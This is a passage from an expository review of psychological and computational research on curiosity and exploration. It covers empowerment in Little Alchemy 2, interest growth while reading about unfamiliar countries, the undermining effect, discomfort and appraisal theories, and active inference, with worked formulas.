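Nothing people did in either picture experiment gave them new abilities, whereas players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2* gain them all the time. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two things at a time to make up to 720 others. Earth and fire make lava, for example. Players can use whatever they make in further combinations. They receive no money or other outside reward. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,691,033 combinations tried by 29,493 players. The average player tried 158 combinations and made 51 things.

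Brändle and colleagues measured empowerment by counting how many different things an item can help make. A human, made from life and clay, leads to 83 other things, while an alien, made from life and space, leads only to a UFO. When the results of actions are certain, the earlier formula for empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, so counting them ranks items in the same order.

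The main rival was a rule that favours items a player has rarely used:

uncertainty value = √(log(combinations tried) ÷ (times this item was used + 1))

After 100 combinations, an item the player has never used has a value of 2.1, and one she has used nine times has 0.7 (using the natural logarithm). Brändle and colleagues call this value uncertainty, but it depends only on counts, so it is closer to novelty than to information gain.

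Players don't know what a combination will make, but they can guess from what the words mean. The researchers approximated these guesses with neural networks trained on word meanings and part of the game's recipes. They compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen. Empowerment (weight 0.38) and uncertainty (weight 0.22) both helped predict the choices. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making things that led to many others.

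Some of the apparent preference for empowerment may be a preference for success. A combination that makes nothing cannot empower anyone, so a player who only wanted her combinations to work would also appear to seek empowerment. To separate the two motives, the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. The weight on empowerment was then 0.08, though this is not strictly comparable with 0.38 because the analysis used the game's real recipes instead of estimates. Even a small effect is statistically clear across millions of choices, so the result suggests that the desire for empowerment was real but fairly weak.

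A further experiment showed how much players relied on their knowledge of the world. In a simplified version of the game, 97 people saw ordinary words and pictures, while another 98 played with the same recipes but saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 with the ordinary words and pictures and slightly negative with the scrambled ones, while the weight on uncertainty was 0.09 in both groups. Such knowledge can overcome the bias of naive empowerment towards familiar places. A player who knows what humans can do has good reason to expect a lot from making a human in the game, even if she has never made one before. But unlike players of the original game, people in this experiment earned 10 cents for each new thing they made, so seeking empowerment also earned them money.

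In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. The players had no assigned goal and were not paid for what they achieved. Adults who achieved more, for example by making tools, also scored higher on empowerment, information gain and entropy. Entropy measures how widely and evenly players spread their visits over different situations, and it equals the average novelty of all the visits, calculated at the end of the game. Among children, overall achievement was related to entropy and empowerment but not to information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may try many actions that have no effect. This would fit with past research, summarised in *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, which found that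 children were more likely than adults to seek out uncertainty.

These results are compatible with both a desire for novelty and a desire for empowerment, but they are weak evidence for either, because skilful players see more of the game and gain more control over it whatever their goal. Adults also got further than artificial agents that had a million steps to explore and a reward based on entropy or information gain, but the agents started without an adult's knowledge of what an axe is for.

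### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people look for the new or for the informative when they explore seems to depend on the experiment. The table includes two earlier studies in which people chose among activities.

| Study | What people explored | Instructions | Main explanations compared | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten and colleagues | Four families of monsters | None, or to learn as much as possible | Share correct, learning progress | Both together |
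| Poli and colleagues (2022) | Three hiding characters | To guess where each would reappear | Learning progress, novelty | Progress for leaving, mostly novelty for choosing the next |
| Xu and colleagues | Ten connected pictures | To find a goal | Novelty, surprise, no intrinsic reward | Novelty |
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | 58 connected pictures, 50 of them in a random region | To find goals worth money | Novelty, information gain, surprise, no intrinsic reward | Novelty |
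| Brändle and colleagues | Combinations of up to 720 things | None in the original game | Empowerment, rarity of use, success | Mostly empowerment and rarity of use, with some role for success |

The experiments disagree partly because people can only show a preference for a property, such as novelty, if the options differ in it. In the monster experiment, players had tried every family 15 times before they could choose freely, so no family was new, but the families differed greatly in how fast people could learn them. In the picture experiments, some places were much rarer than others, but viewing a picture isn't a task people get better at, so it is hard to say how much learning progress each one offered. *Little Alchemy 2* is the most likely to reveal a preference for empowerment, because the number of other items each item leads to ranges from none to dozens.

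People may also change what they look for to suit the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that people would seek uncertainty instead of novelty if they had to draw an accurate map. In the monster experiment, an instruction to learn led people to choose harder families. This flexibility would make sense, because the most useful reward depends on the environment, as the simulated mazes showed.

Which model fits best also depends on which models are compared. In 2021, novelty fit behavior better than surprise, but the study did not test information gain. In 2025, novelty fit better than information gain, but the study did not test learning progress or empowerment. Brändle and colleagues tested neither information gain nor learning progress. The 2025 comparison also gave each model at most one intrinsic reward, so it could not show whether a mixture of novelty and information gain, which worked well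 in simulated mazes, would describe people better than novelty alone.

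## Does knowing more about a subject make people want to know more?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, which is long enough to show what people want to know next. Models of interest predict what happens over longer periods. Their most important prediction is the self-boosting effect, in which knowledge of a subject raises the value of learning more about it.

### Which comes first?

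Knowledge of a subject and interest in it usually go together. Alexander and colleagues (1995), in *Interrelationship of Knowledge, Interest, and Recall*, tested 47 premedical and graduate students on human immunology, then 78 undergraduates. They grouped students with similar levels of knowledge, interest and recall, and the groups tended to fit a model in which knowledge and interest develop together. *What counts*, a study based on the same model, found that college students' knowledge of educational psychology and interest in it both increased during the study.

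These results don't show that knowledge causes interest. Someone who already likes biology may choose to study medicine and then learn immunology because the course requires it. The students' results in immunology also generally followed the same pattern as their results in physics. A loop in which knowledge and interest increase each other works on one subject at a time, so the similarity suggests a broader cause, such as a liking for science or years of science classes.

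Rotgans and Schmidt (2017), in *The relation between individual interest and knowledge acquisition*, concluded that interest is a by-product of learning and does not cause it. To find the direction of causation, they used a cross-lagged panel analysis of data from 186 students at schools in Singapore. This method uses repeated measurements of knowledge and interest to test whether students who knew more at first became more interested than others who started with the same interest, and whether students who were more interested at first learned more than others who started with the same knowledge. They also ran two quasi-experiments, which lack the full random assignment of a true experiment, with 68 and 108 students. Most researchers assume that interest causes learning. In *Rejoinder to Hidi and Renninger (2017)*, Rotgans and Schmidt object that the evidence for this consists mainly of correlations,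 which would also appear if learning caused interest or if each caused the other.

This supports one half of the loop, that knowledge increases interest, and contradicts the other, that interest leads students to learn more. However, in the reward-learning framework, interest works mainly by making people search for information, so it has little chance to affect learning in a classroom where everyone has to study the same material for the same length of time. Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger, who proposed the four phases of interest, also criticised the use of the cross-lagged method here. The method cannot rule out an unmeasured cause, such as a good teacher whose lessons first improve students' knowledge and later their interest.

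### Ten texts about a country

An experimenter can control what people know by choosing a subject they know almost nothing about. Fastrich and Murayama (2020), in *Development of interest and role of choice during sequential knowledge acquisition*, used 24 countries that most Americans know little about, such as Lesotho, Moldova and Burkina Faso. In their first study, 47 American adults had half an hour to cover as many of these countries as they could. The program skipped any country that a participant had visited, knew someone from or found fairly familiar. For each country, participants read ten texts in random order, each about 100 words long, on topics such as its geography, religion and early history. After each text, they rated how interesting they found the country on a scale from 1 to 7.

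The fitted curve for the average participant was

interest = 3.68 + 0.105 × texts read − 0.007 × (texts read)²

Interest rose only a little, from about 3.8 on a seven-point scale after the first text to about 4.1 after the seventh or eighth, and then fell very slightly. Everyone read all ten texts about a country before moving on, so the rise does not come from people dropping the countries that bored them.

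The shape of the curve is a bigger problem for the self-boosting effect than its size. In the time-zone example, where each answer was more rewarding than the last, the expected value rose by 0.09, then 0.12, then 0.15. If every answer had been equally rewarding, the increases would have been 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04. Participants' interest followed the second pattern, with growth that slowed and then stopped. An ordinary learning rule with some boredom at the end would produce this curve even if knowledge did not make further knowledge more rewarding.

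The result doesn't rule out self-boosting. A curve of this type can bend in only one direction, so it could miss a brief acceleration at the start. Boredom may also have hidden a real boost, since participants read ten texts in a row about one small country. Fastrich and Murayama expected interest to fall eventually, because the framework allows for people feeling that they know enough. But Loewenstein's theory of knowledge gaps predicts the same rise and fall, so the curve can't show which theory is right.

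### Familiarity, liking and choice

Participants' interest might have grown because the countries became familiar, regardless of what the texts taught them. To test familiarity without knowledge, Chen, Whatley and colleagues (2025), in *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers*, showed 139 students 30 trivia questions without the answers, then repeated them among 30 new ones. Students were no more curious about a question the second time, and they were more curious about the new questions than the repeated ones. Familiarity alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why interest in the countries grew, although there is much less to become familiar with in a trivia question than in a country.

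In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had people guess the answers first. Curiosity then rose from the first presentation to the second, and people were more curious about the repeated questions. They had learned nothing new about the answers, so thinking about a question can apparently make people more curious even when they don't gain knowledge. Readers of the country texts may have been guessing too, for example about why Lesotho's climate is so cool.

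How much participants liked each country explains part of the growth in their interest. When Fastrich and Murayama controlled for participants' ratings of liking, the initial growth fell from 0.105 to 0.084 points per text. People who found a country slightly familiar at the start were more interested in it overall, but their interest did not grow faster.

Letting people choose their topics made a larger difference. In a second study, 75 people read up to four compulsory texts about a country and could then keep reading about it or move to another. Half of them chose the topic of each further text, and the program chose at random for the rest. For countries that people read about to the end, the initial growth was about 0.65 points per text with a choice of topic and 0.24 without. A replication with 187 people found broadly the same results, though the effect of choice on growth was only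 marginally significant.

The first study gives the better estimate of what knowledge does by itself. Growth was faster in the second study, even for people who could not choose topics, but participants there decided when to stop, so the countries they read about to the end were mostly the ones they were enjoying. People who can choose topics tend to read the most appealing texts first and leave the dull ones until last, which may be why interest also fell more steeply in the group with a choice.

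### When knowledge raises curiosity and when it satisfies it

The framework proposes that knowledge raises interest partly by revealing new questions and partly by making a subject seem more important. Some experiments have changed one of these factors directly. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, some people saw an illustration of the gaps in their knowledge. Compared with a control group, those who already knew a third of the material were more likely to go on and read, while those shown that they knew everything were less likely to. The illustration made no difference to people who knew two thirds. It also seemed to encourage people who knew nothing, but there were few of them and a pilot experiment did not find this effect. A little knowledge may therefore raise curiosity mainly when people can see what they still don't know.

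In two experiments by Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo, people became more curious about a scientific topic, and searched for more information on it, when they came to see it as useful. Interesting facts about the topic alone did not change their curiosity. This is some evidence against any version of the self-boosting effect in which each satisfying fact automatically makes people want the next.

Learning can also reduce curiosity. Rotgans and Schmidt (2014), in *Situational interest and learning*, followed 86 students through a three-hour lesson about a problem, and their interest fell as they learned more about it. Wade and Kidd, in *Influence of Topic Knowledge on Curiosity*, played people parts of unfamiliar news stories, varying how many sentences they heard and how many were left. When people felt they knew a moderate amount, they were most curious and less likely to switch to something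 else.

Someone who has finished a lesson about one problem, or knows how a news story ends, has little left to find out about it, but there is always more to learn about a subject such as astronomy. Knowledge could therefore satisfy curiosity about a particular problem while raising interest in the subject it belongs to. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people about both the problem and the subject. If so, a student who has just solved a problem about eclipses should be less curious about that problem and more willing to choose another one in astronomy.

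### Do people find different things interesting?

If small early differences grow through self-boosting, people should end up with very different interests. *The Role of Interest in Memory for Trivia Questions* (Fastrich, Kerr and colleagues, 2017) measured how much people differ. Each of 1,898 American adults saw 66 questions drawn at random from a large pool, guessed the answers and rated their curiosity from 1 to 10. They then saw each answer and rated how interesting it was. The analysis covered 244 questions and left out those that people had answered correctly.

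The researchers divided the variation in these ratings into three parts.

| Source of variation | Curiosity before the answer | Interest after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions appeal to everyone more than others | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Some people give higher ratings to everything | 52.6% | 50.3% |
| Particular people prefer particular questions, plus random error | 45.0% | 45.4% |

Hardly any of the variation came from some questions being more interesting to everyone, so a teacher would find it hard to choose a fact that fascinates the whole class. The questions did differ in other ways, since the same analysis attributed 12.3% of the variation in people's confidence to them.

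The last row is an upper limit on how selective people are, because it includes random error. If someone rates a question 7 today but would have rated it 5 tomorrow, the difference is counted as personal taste. Researchers could separate taste from error by having people rate the same questions twice. The second row is also ambiguous, since a person who rates everything 9 may be very curious or may just tend to give high ratings.

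Even if all 45% were personal taste, that would not show how people acquired their tastes. Selectivity predicts that tastes depend on early encounters. The most direct test would assign those encounters at random, for example by having some people read three good texts about Chad and others three about Moldova. If both groups could then choose what to read over the next few weeks, each should favour the country it had already read about. Selectivity also predicts that tastes cluster, so someone curious about one astronomy question will be curious about most of the others.

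### How easily does interest break?

The framework also describes new interests as vulnerable. In the experiments on countries, the best evidence for this comes from when people stopped reading. Fastrich and Murayama analysed 61 people from the second study and found that a recent drop in interest predicted who would leave, but the current level did not. Of two people who both rated a country 5, the one who had rated it 6 a moment earlier was more likely to leave than the one who had rated it 4. People often left while they were still more interested than they had been at the start, so a slight decline was enough. This resembles the finding that people leave an activity when their learning progress falls. But leaving was easy, because another country was one click away, and some people may have wanted variety.

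*How individual interest influences situational interest* (Rotgans and Schmidt, 2017) measured students' situational interest seven times during a task. Students with a stronger individual interest in the subject were more interested at the beginning, but this advantage then faded, which suggests that a lasting interest doesn't protect people from dull stretches. Situational interest predicted how much students learned, but individual interest did not. Perhaps individual interest matters more after class, when some students pick the subject up again and others forget about it.

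Most research on how people lose interest concerns the undermining effect, in which people who are paid for an enjoyable activity do less of it once the pay stops than people who were never paid. Standard reinforcement learning does not predict this. Suppose a player gets 0.4 in enjoyment from a game and is also paid 0.5 to play it, so she comes to expect 0.9. When the pay stops, each game is worth only 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.3 her expected value falls to 0.75, then 0.65, and keeps approaching 0.4, the value for someone who was never paid. If she understands at once that the pay is over, her expectation may fall to 0.4 immediately, but no further. To explain undermining, a model must include something else, such as a loss of the feeling that she is playing by choice.

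In 2010, Murayama and colleagues looked for the undermining effect in the brain. People in a scanner played a game of trying to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. Those who had earned money for their successes later played less in their free time than those who had not, and activity in their striatum also fell. A later study by Albrecht and colleagues did not find this fall in activity after payment, and found that activity stayed the same or rose after praise.

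In *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, Ayabe compared money and applause as rewards in the same game. Of 54 adults, a third earned 200 yen for each success, a third heard applause and a third received neither. All three groups then played a second session without rewards. After each session, participants had three minutes alone with the game and some magazines, and the researchers secretly counted how often they played.

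| Group | Change in number of games played | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Money | −1.80 | −4.01 to −0.45 |
| Applause | −1.42 | −3.44 to 0.17 |
| Neither | −1.17 | −2.96 to 0.19 |

Ayabe treats this as cautious support for the view that money undermines motivation and applause does not, because only the money group's interval lies entirely below zero. But the three groups behaved much alike. People who had earned money cut back by 0.61 games more than people who had received nothing, and the interval for that difference runs from −2.78 to 1.56. The data are compatible with a large undermining effect, no effect or the opposite effect, so they provide little evidence about whether money is more harmful than applause.

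The brain scans and the questionnaires also gave conflicting results. Activity in reward-related regions fell in the group that received nothing but not in the other two, which is nearly the reverse of undermining. When people rated their enjoyment afterward, it had declined only in the other two groups. Ayabe trusts the scans more, arguing that people remember their enjoyment poorly. But changes in brain activity did not predict changes in how often people played, so it is unclear what the scans measured.

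These experiments are a poor test of vulnerability because there is almost nothing to learn about stopping a stopwatch, so the players had no growing knowledge to protect them. A better experiment would give the same boring lesson to beginners and enthusiasts and count how many of each came back.

### Do people underestimate how much they will enjoy learning?

People might miss out on interests because they underestimate how much they would enjoy them. The evidence for such underestimates comes mostly from dull tasks. In 2022, Aya Hatano, Murayama and colleagues published six experiments in which people predicted how much they would enjoy sitting in a quiet room with nothing to do, for 20 minutes in some versions. They consistently enjoyed it more than they had predicted. When people could check the news online instead, they tended to avoid the quiet room, even though those who sat in it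 were about as engaged as those who read the news. Kuratomi and colleagues found a similar underestimate for a long, repetitive task with no pay for good performance.

These experiments show that people can be too pessimistic about doing something without a reward, but not that they underestimate learning, because the participants had nothing in particular to learn. A very low prediction is also more likely to be too low than too high.

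Trivia question ratings from Fastrich and colleagues provide a rough check with real information. On average, people rated their curiosity at 6.75 before seeing an answer and their interest at 6.67 afterward. If they generally underestimated how rewarding answers would be, the interest rating should have been clearly higher. They were less accurate about individual questions, for which the two ratings correlated at only 0.53. The comparison is imperfect because being curious about an answer is not the same as predicting how interesting it will be.

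Unrelated trivia questions may also fail to show whether people underestimate how much they will enjoy learning. If people make this error because the rewards of learning grow as they learn more, it should appear only when each piece of knowledge builds on the last. Researchers could ask people before a ten-week course how much they expect to enjoy the final class, then ask them at that class how much they are enjoying it.

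### What a test over months would have to measure

Most of the models describe choices that people made in a single session, while the interests they are meant to explain take months or years to develop. The review *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest* concludes that it remains unclear how momentary states become lasting ones, and calls for both long-term studies and studies of learning moment by moment. Researchers need to combine the two, because a survey at the start and end of a school year can show that interest grew, but not whether a run of satisfying answers caused the growth.

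The experiment on countries could be extended fairly easily. Researchers would randomly assign each person one country to read a lot about and another to read only a little about, so earlier liking could not explain any difference in interest. After a week, when boredom had worn off, everyone would choose among new texts about both countries. A general habit of reading would raise interest in both countries equally. If knowing more about a subject makes learning more about it more valuable, people should prefer the country they know more about, and their interest in it should start higher than it did the first time and take longer to peak.

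At each visit, the researchers would need to record how rewarding people expected a text to be and how rewarding they found it, since the learning rule depends on the difference. They would also need to test what people had learned, which Fastrich and Murayama did not do, and record the questions people asked. If knowledge makes people want to know more by raising new questions, people who ask more questions should return more often. If it does so by making later texts more rewarding, people should find texts more rewarding as their knowledge grows, even when the texts are equally well written.

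What people do between visits matters most, because nobody is telling them to read then. The researchers could count the articles participants look up, the time they spend and the people they talk to about the country. They would also have to record how easy it was to find material and whether a friend or teacher encouraged the participants, because either may lead people to read more without valuing the knowledge more. They would also have to keep track of people who lost interest. Someone who has stopped caring about Lesotho is unlikely to answer a questionnaire about it, and losing such people from the study would make interest seem much more lasting than it is.

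## Can curiosity be explained without a reward for knowledge?

People will wait, spend tokens and risk electric shocks for answers they can't use. This makes sense if knowledge is a reward, but people might instead search because ignorance is uncomfortable, because a question arouses an emotion, or because learning helps them avoid surprises later. Some psychologists also doubt that calling an answer a reward explains anything.

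### Curiosity as discomfort

Berlyne and Loewenstein saw curiosity as much like an itch, which people scratch to make it stop rather than because they value scratching. *Piquing Curiosity*, a paper on déjà vu, quotes Berlyne's description of curiosity as a "condition of discomfort, due to inadequacy of information". Unfamiliar things may be dangerous, so being bothered by ignorance could help an animal survive. Someone who finds a strange insect on her sleeve inspects it until she knows what it is, and then relaxes.

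This account explains why curiosity can feel urgent and why it disappears once a person has the answer. It also explains some behaviour that looks foolish. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan in which people waited four minutes beside a box of trick pens. Ten pens with red stickers gave a painful shock when clicked, ten with green stickers did not, and ten with yellow stickers might or might not. On average, people clicked 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green ones and 1.0 red ones. They can hardly have expected to enjoy finding out which yellow pens would hurt, but not knowing may well have bothered them.

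Reinforcement learning can represent discomfort as a negative reward for every moment that a question stays open. With a penalty of 0.1 a minute, the woman at the bus stop would look up time zones to end the penalty, just as she would if the answer carried a reward of 0.5. But the two accounts differ on whether she should let herself become curious. Suppose she can read a riddle on a poster and knows that the answer is at the next stop, five minutes away. If curiosity is only a discomfort, she should look away, because reading the riddle would bring a total penalty of 0.5 and no reward, whereas she has a reason to read it if the answer is a reward.

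People seek out riddles, crosswords and detective novels, which raise questions so that readers can enjoy answering them. Loewenstein allowed that satisfying curiosity can be pleasant enough to make up for the discomfort of being curious. But if an answer brings more pleasure than the ignorance took away, it is a reward in its own right, and his account differs little from one that includes a reward for knowledge.

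Animals also seem to seek out the unknown. Hungry rats sometimes explore before they eat, and in a 2006 study by Michael Kuba and colleagues that Nagel describes, octopuses explored plastic toys equally often whether or not they were hungry. Animals might approach strange places and objects because these disturb them until they have examined them. However, most of the octopuses in a related study went on to pass the toys from arm to arm or tow them through the water, which is harder to explain as relief from the discomfort of not knowing what the toys were.

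The philosopher Peter Carruthers has proposed a version of this account in which an animal needn't understand that it is ignorant. A cat that meets a mechanical toy is torn between stalking it like a mouse, patting it like a ball and chasing it like paper on a string. Because the cat can't settle on one response, it investigates, and the end of its indecision is rewarding. Nagel objects that curious animals often act when nothing has made them hesitate. A false belief could also end the indecision, since a cat that mistook the toy for a mouse would be just as decisive. Similarly, a person who wanted only relief should be as happy to forget a question as to learn the answer. Nagel's own view is itself a theory of reward, in which curiosity aims at knowledge and animals pursue that knowledge through an appetite for surprise.

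### Wanting and liking

Supporters of the reward-learning framework explain the urgency of curiosity using the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between liking, the pleasure a reward brings, and wanting, the pull towards it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette without expecting to enjoy it much. In the same way, a knowledge gap could make someone want an answer badly even if she isn't uncomfortable and doesn't expect much pleasure from the answer. This fits the results with the trick pens, and also the players who waited to see how far they could have inflated a balloon, although finding out made them feel worse.

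The distinction between liking and wanting makes the framework harder to test, because a researcher could explain any result by attributing enjoyable curiosity to liking and any other kind to wanting. Researchers therefore need to ask people separately how much they want an answer, how much they expect to enjoy it and how they feel while they wait. If discomfort drives curiosity, people who want an answer more should feel worse until they get it, whereas if wanting drives it, desire can rise without any change in mood. This test may not fully separate the two explanations, because some inconclusive evidence suggests that animals make unhappy faces while wanting something.

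The best-known evidence that curiosity involves discomfort comes from a 2012 brain imaging study by Marieke Jepma and colleagues, in which people viewed blurred pictures. According to *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025), the blurred pictures activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with conflict and arousal. When people's curiosity was relieved, activity rose in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, which respond to rewards.

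Both theories can explain this pattern. The anterior cingulate cortex is involved in many things, including expecting a reward, and arousal can be pleasant, as it is before a party. The activity in the striatum doesn't distinguish the theories either, since people welcome both the end of a discomfort and the arrival of a reward. The striatal activity in the students in Kang's study as they read trivia questions suggests that they were looking forward to something, but that evidence was weak, and curiosity about a trivia question may not feel like curiosity about a blurred picture. Ordinary Americans described curiosity as pleasant in the survey by Aslan and colleagues, but they were defining a word, not reporting how they felt while waiting for an answer.

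### Why people ignore most gaps

Erdemli and colleagues argue that neither Loewenstein's theory nor reward theories explain why people pursue a few gaps in their knowledge and ignore the rest. They point out that if noticing a gap were enough to make people want to fill it, encyclopedias would be addictive, because every page contains something the reader doesn't know.

The model by Erdemli and colleagues adds an appraisal, a quick and automatic judgement of what something means for the person. A gap in knowledge arouses curiosity if it seems new, relevant and promising, and if the person feels able to cope with the answer. They consider curiosity an emotion, with its own feeling, bodily changes and urge to act. In their model, this emotion gives the answer its reward value, so the model keeps the reward and explains where it comes from. The person then looks forward to the answer, searches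 for it and adjusts her expectations afterwards, much as in the reward-learning framework.

The model's most distinctive claim is that if a gap matters to someone but she doubts that she can cope with the answer, she becomes anxious and avoids it. For example, a woman who suspects her husband of an affair may want to find out the truth if she could leave him or repair the marriage, but may prefer not to know if she can't afford a divorce. The same idea could explain why people enjoy gossip and true-crime stories, which are unpleasant but easy to cope with from a distance.

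Erdemli and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple one shows what their claim implies:

curiosity = relevance × (ability to cope − 0.5)

A negative value means avoidance. If relevance is 0.9, curiosity is 0.27 for someone whose ability to cope is 0.8, and −0.27 for someone whose ability is 0.2. If relevance is 0.1, curiosity is 0.03 for the first person and −0.03 for the second. Greater relevance therefore makes confident people more curious and helpless people more avoidant. A model that added relevance and ability to cope would predict that greater relevance makes everyone more curious. Researchers could test this by offering people medical results that vary in importance and in whether a treatment exists.

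Much of the evidence consists of ratings. Paul Silvia found that people were more interested in things they judged to be new, complex and still understandable. Such judgements might cause interest, but being interested in a poem may also make a person more confident of understanding it. The physical evidence is no more decisive. Kang and colleagues found that people's pupils widened when they were curious, but pupils also widen with effort and other kinds of arousal.

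"Coping" also needs a narrow definition. In Liquin's experiment, students were no less curious about an answer when they had to solve a hard word puzzle to see it. The puzzle made the answer harder to obtain but no harder to understand or live with, so the result doesn't contradict the appraisal model. It does show that a general feeling of "I can manage this" doesn't determine curiosity.

The reward-learning framework already allows for people ignoring knowledge gaps that promise little reward and avoiding bad news. A supporter could treat the appraisals as the inputs from which people estimate that reward, and add that bad news hurts more when nothing can be done about it. The two theories are then compatible, but the appraisal model describes in more detail which gaps people will pursue. Its weakness is the number of appraisals it allows, including novelty, pleasantness, uncertainty, relevance,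 coping and social norms. Until researchers specify how much each one counts, the model can explain almost any choice after the fact.

### Seeking information to avoid surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference has no separate reward for knowledge. In this theory, agents act to avoid surprise, but "surprise" has an unusual meaning, so an agent can avoid it and still be curious. Each agent has a set of preferred probabilities, which describe what normally happens to an agent of its kind, and an event is surprising if it is improbable under them. A fish expects to be in water, so being on land is surprising for a fish as well as bad for it. An agent that avoids surprise in this sense also pursues what it needs.

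To choose an action, the agent calculates its expected free energy, which it tries to keep as low as possible. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, show that this quantity divides into two parts:

expected free energy = average of −log₂(preferred probability of the outcome) − expected information gain

The first part is large when an action is likely to lead to outcomes the agent doesn't prefer. The second part lowers the total for actions that should teach the agent something. Information gain here measures how much an observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about what caused it. The formula for the arcade machines compared predictions instead, so the numbers differ.

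Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, distinguish between an agent learning the current state of the world, such as whether there is milk in its tea, and learning how the world works, such as what milky tea tastes like. An agent learns the current state by looking for clear signs of it, as a bird flies to a vantage point to see where its prey is. To learn how the world works, it has to try things whose results it can't yet predict.

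They demonstrated this with a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. The left arm always contained a small reward. The right arm sometimes contained a large one, but the rat didn't know how often. An example with invented numbers shows how the equation works here. Suppose the rat's preferred probabilities are 0.50 for the large reward, 0.32 for the small one and 0.18 for nothing. It starts as if it had already visited the right arm twice, finding the large reward once and nothing the other time.

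| Choice | Cost of likely outcomes | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Right arm, first visit | 1.74 | 0.28 | 1.46 |
| Right arm, after 8 visits with 4 rewards | 1.74 | 0.07 | 1.67 |

The right arm's likely outcomes are slightly worse than the left arm's, but the rat tries the right arm first because it has something to learn there. After eight visits, it knows the odds well enough to prefer the left arm. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' simulated rat also favoured the risky arm at first. In another version of the task, the rat had a reason to take some actions because they revealed whether the chance of a large reward was currently high or low. These simulations show what follows from the equations, but they are not evidence that real rats or people use them.

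### A different derivation or different behaviour?

The formula looks very much like an ordinary reward with a bonus for information. Sweeney and colleagues make the connection explicit. If the logarithm of an outcome's preferred probability counts as its utility, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising

utility + information gain

A reinforcement learner could use a more general formula, utility + w × information gain, where w is the weight it gives to information. Active inference fixes w at 1, but no behavioural experiment on single choices could distinguish an active inference agent from a learner with a different positive w. For example, if a learner has w = 3, dividing its formula by 3 gives utility ÷ 3 + information gain, which ranks every action in the same order. This is the formula of an active inference agent whose preferences are a third as strong. If that agent's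 choices are also three times as sensitive to differences in value, it chooses each action with the same probability as the learner.

Active inference differs from theories that reward something other than information gain. In the experiment with 50 random pictures, novelty predicted people's choices better than information gain did. If that result holds up, it is a problem for any theory in which people seek only information gain and preferred outcomes, whether or not the theory calls information a reward.

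The two approaches can also make different predictions about learning. In the reward-learning framework, a run of disappointing answers lowers the value of the next one. In the formula for expected free energy, the value of information depends on how much it should change the agent's beliefs, which earlier disappointments don't affect. Suppose two sets of trivia answers are equally informative, but one is delightful and the other dull. The reward-learning framework predicts that after several answers of each kind, people will search more for the delightful kind. Active inference could explain this only through a preference for delightful answers or a habit, neither of which follows from the value it places on information.

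In a commentary on *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior*, van Lieshout, Friston and two colleagues argue that people's preferences are too varied to reduce to a single reward. They imagine a student dividing an evening between reading an article for an exam and cooking for friends, whose choice depends on what kind of student she thinks she is. But utility theory can also assign values to good marks, friendship and living up to her idea of herself. Since a preferred probability can be converted into a utility, the example doesn't distinguish their account from utility theory.

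In their response, Murayama and Jach say that the reward-learning framework is compatible with active inference. But they doubt that anyone could efficiently calculate expected information gain from a lifetime of experience, and suggest that people use shortcuts. This objection applies equally to reinforcement learners that seek information gain.

### Does "reward" explain anything?

A reward for knowledge explains nothing if it only names what people already do. A "reward for gossiping" would fit gossip just as well.

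Murayama and Jach make a related criticism of psychology's motivation constructs, such as the "need for competence", a basic need to feel mastery and success. Psychologists use this need to explain why monkeys solve puzzles and why people study for years. Murayama and Jach object that the need is a black box. Psychologists can use it to predict that people will seek mastery, but not to explain what happens in people's minds when they do, and it can make researchers feel that no question remains. Murayama and Jach don't think such explanations are circular, because a need inferred from one kind of behaviour can predict others.

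They propose to describe the mental steps instead. A program can detect gaps in its knowledge, estimate the reward from filling them, search for information and add what it finds. Such a program will keep learning as if it needed competence, although no part of it represents that need. In their view, people observe this kind of regularity in themselves and call it a motivation.

This argument can also be made against the reward-learning framework, and Murayama and Jach partly make it themselves. They acknowledge that the framework assumes a motivation to seek rewarding information. They also warn that adding a "bonus" to a formula for the behaviour being explained doesn't reveal where that behaviour comes from, even though the result is mathematical. For example, a fixed bonus of 0.5 for every answer wouldn't explain why people seek answers. A reward that depends on how often someone has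 visited a place explains more, because it determines where she will go next and when she will lose interest. It still doesn't explain why rarely visited places are rewarding, which is a question for research on evolution and the brain.

The other commentaries disagree about how far this criticism should go. Rex Wright and two colleagues reply that several older theories already treat motivation as something to explain. Patricia Alexander doubts that any such model can capture the mind, because so many influences interact outside people's awareness. Eliana Vassena and Jacqueline Gottlieb support the search for mechanisms but want it to include effort. They point out that people learn how much effort a task takes the same way they learn how rewarding it is. If so, a student might give up a subject because she has learned to expect hard work, even though she values the knowledge as much as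 before.

In a commentary, Franz Wurm and two colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. They want researchers to test models against brain activity as well as behaviour, and warn that reinforcement learning itself may fail that test. Some evidence suggests that the brain directly adjusts its tendency to choose an action, without storing the action's value. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues also proposed an explanation of dopamine activity that doesn't rely on the usual learning model. If either idea is right, people might still come to seek more of the knowledge that satisfied them, but not by updating a value as in the worked examples.

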